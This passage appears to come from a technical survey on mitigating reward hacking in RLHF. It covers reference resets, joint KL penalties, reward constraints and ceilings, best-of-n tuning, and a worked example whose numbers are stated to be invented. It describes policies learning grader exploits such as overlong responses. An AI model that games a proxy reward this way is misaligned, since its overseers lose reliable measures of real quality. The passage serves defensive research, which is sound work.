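In a long training run, a fixed reference policy can halt learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training with verifiers stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence dominates the objective. ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimizer's state. The penalty then restarts from zero, so the policy can keep changing.

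A reset also carries any exploit that the policy has already learned into the new reference. In the earlier example, a second round raised the capped exploit's share from 13% to 96%. The KL divergence from that round's own reference is only 1.8 nats, and the total for the two rounds is 2.3 nats, but the policy is 6.4 nats from the original model. A developer who uses resets should therefore also keep measuring the distance from the original model, and reset only to a checkpoint that has passed a gold evaluation.

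ProRL resets when the reward has stagnated, while *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* resets after a fixed number of steps. Resets helped on most of its summarization runs, but the results on AlpacaFarm were less impressive:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |

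Resets made little difference for the two smaller models and lowered the largest one's win rate by 3.6 points. Among three reward models tested with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, resets worked best with the most accurate one. This would be expected if each reset preserves whatever the policy has learned from the grader so far.

### Pulling toward the original and current policies together

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the KL penalty and PPO's limit on probability ratios increasingly conflict as the policy moves away from where it started. They combine the two restraints in one objective:

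$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A(y)] - \text{beta} \times \left[\alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1 - \alpha)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\right].$$

$A$ is the advantage, $\pi_0$ is the original policy, $\pi_t$ is the policy before the current update, and $\alpha$ divides the penalty between them. The best next policy is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{A(y)/\text{beta}},$$

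so the reference is a blend of the two policies and moves along with training.

We can work out where repeated updates lead. Once the policy stops changing, the next policy equals $\pi_t$, and solving for it gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{A(y)/(\alpha \times \text{beta})}.$$

This is the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of $\alpha \times \text{beta}$. So beta mostly sets the speed of each update, while the product decides how far the policy can eventually go. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a beta of 0.05, two values from He and colleagues' tests, the product is only 0.005. (Their main method also divides advantages by their standard deviation in each batch, so this number isn't directly comparable with a beta for raw scores.)

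At an $\alpha$ of 0, nothing keeps the policy close to the original. He et al. saw exploitation at this setting. Responses became unnecessarily long, and 8% lacked the end-of-response marker. Until $\alpha$ reached 0, reducing it had steadily improved performance but also made responses longer.

On a helpfulness task, PPO with the combined penalty won 88.4% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 80.9% for ordinary PPO. Keeping the ratio limit as well raised the combined penalty's win rate to 90.4%. The main method, DAR, replaces PPO's update with supervised training that gives more weight to responses with high advantages. Averaged over summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, DAR won 92.4% of comparisons with the original model, against 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summarization (98.3% against 83.0%), and the two were nearly tied on harmlessness.

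These verdicts for DAR and GRPO came from a different model than the training judge, which makes them more credible. But they describe each method's best checkpoint, so they don't show how quality changes if training continues. The paper also reports that DAR earns more reward for a given amount of KL regularization, but the KL figure for DAR is the weighted sum of both divergences. When $\alpha$ is small, that sum mostly measures distance from the latest policy, which is always close by.

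### Turning a useful score into a target

Moskovitz and colleagues limit the average reward itself. The proxy point is their term for the score beyond which more proxy reward means lower quality. To find it, they trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, without a KL penalty, on one of two proxy rewards. The first, METEOR, measures overlap with a reference reply, and the second checked whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. The gold reward, an average of other text-quality measures, rose and then fell as either proxy reward increased.

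The proxy points shift when a policy trains on both rewards, because the rewards are correlated. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the gold scores from all the runs and took its highest point as a joint target. This joint target worked better than the two separate ones.

Their best method trains the policy to stay as close as possible to the original model while keeping each average reward at its target, using a learned weight for each reward. The weight rises when the reward is below its target and falls when it is above. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the reward back down, whereas a ceiling only removes the incentive to go higher.

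This method outperformed PPO with fixed weights when both had ten runs for tuning, and it stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Lowering the targets by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off lower. Raising them by 10% also hurt. A small overshoot can do more damage than its size suggests, because while a target remains out of reach, the policy keeps increasing the proxy rewards regardless of the KL divergence.

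The constraint applies only to the average score, so a policy can meet the target with some exploitative responses that score far above it and others that score below. A ceiling on individual scores would prevent this. The evidence is also limited to one task, a small model and automatic measures of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the approach to a language-model-based reward model. It repeats the search for the proxy point several times and uses the most conservative result.

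Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the targets within a single run. Each time the policy reached a pair of targets, they measured its gold score and used the Nelder–Mead search algorithm to choose the next pair. This performed well and took 256,000 training steps, compared with 1.28 million for ten tuning runs of 128,000 steps each. They caution that the range of achievable targets was small, so the search may have started near a good answer by chance.

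### Choosing n for best-of-n

Best-of-n is easier to tune because it leaves the model unchanged, so one set of scored responses is enough to predict quality at every $n$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses this in a procedure called HedgeTune. It converts each proxy score to a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ random percentiles has density $n u^{n-1}$, so if responses at percentile $u$ have an average gold reward of $g(u)$, the expected gold reward of best-of-n is

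$$\int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The best $n$ is where the derivative with respect to $n$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0.$$

Suppose the gold reward equals the response's percentile in grader score for the lower 95% of responses, but the top 5% are exploits worth 0. If we select the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, the expected gold reward is $\frac{n}{n+1} \times 0.95^{n+1}$. It is 0.45 for a single response, peaks at 0.62 for $n = 4$, and falls to 0.07 for $n = 50$, because the highest-scoring of 50 responses is almost always an exploit.

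Under the paper's assumptions, the gold reward provably has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, so a simple numerical search can find it. That point can be a minimum, if the reward first falls and then recovers, so a developer should check the curve on both sides.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer selection rule that keeps a response with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and a very large $\lambda$ reproduces best-of-n. In a test where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached roughly 50. The researchers also trained small reward models on preferences with 25% label noise. When the proxy and gold rewards always conflicted, the best $\lambda$ was 0, which means ignoring the reward model.

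### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a policy with PPO and no KL penalty. The proxy reward is how much higher, on average, the reward model scores the policy's responses than reference responses. The gold reward is the policy's win rate against the original model on 1,000 prompts, as measured by a held-out judge.

| Step | Proxy reward | Gold win rate | KL divergence in nats |
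|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 57% | 2 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 64% | 5 |
| 300 | 2.1 | 69% | 9 |
| 400 | 2.6 | 70% | 14 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 66% | 21 |
| 600 | 3.9 | 57% | 30 |

The proxy and gold rewards part around step 400. The gold win rate is highest there, but only 1 point above step 300, which is within the noise. Step 300 also needs 5 fewer nats, so the developer treats it as the limit. (Under PAR, the reward would rise only from about 0.89 to 0.98 over the last 300 steps, and this levelling-off would be a rough signal to stop even without a gold judge.)

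The developer can use the table to make a good first guess at beta. With a KL penalty, another nat of KL divergence is worthwhile only if it raises the proxy reward by more than beta. Each nat adds 0.6/4 = 0.15 points between steps 200 and 300, and 0.5/5 = 0.10 between steps 300 and 400. A beta of about 0.12 should therefore stop the policy near 9 nats. A penalized run may gain more reward per nat and go somewhat further, so the developer should check where it settles.

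Choosing a ceiling requires the scores of individual responses, and the table has only averages. Suppose responses with a lead between 2 and 3 win 71% of gold comparisons, those with a lead between 3 and 4 win 72%, and those with a lead above 4 win 45%. A ceiling at a lead of 3 then removes the incentive to reach leads above 4, where the win rate drops, and gives up almost no real improvement.

| Method | Setting |
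|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keep the checkpoint from step 300 |
| Fixed KL penalty | Start with a beta of 0.12 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Target 9 nats |
| Joint penalty toward original and current policies | α × beta = 0.12, for example 0.1 × 1.2 |
| Constraint on the average reward | Target an average lead of 2.1 |
| Reward ceiling | Cap each response's lead at 3 |
| Reference reset | Reset at step 300, after reading a sample of responses |
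| Best-of-n | Score a separate set of responses from the original model |

ProRL's rule wouldn't trigger a reset in this run, because the proxy reward doesn't stagnate. If the developer later doubles the reward model's training data, the budget rule based on $\log M$ suggests raising the KL target by about 0.7 nats, to 9.7.

The developer then retrains with the chosen setting and grades the new checkpoints on fresh prompts. If the gold win rate at 9 nats is still near 69%, the limit can stay. If quality scores from a second judge, taken from another model family, were already falling at step 200, the first judge probably shares an error with the reward model, and the KL target should drop to 5 nats or less.
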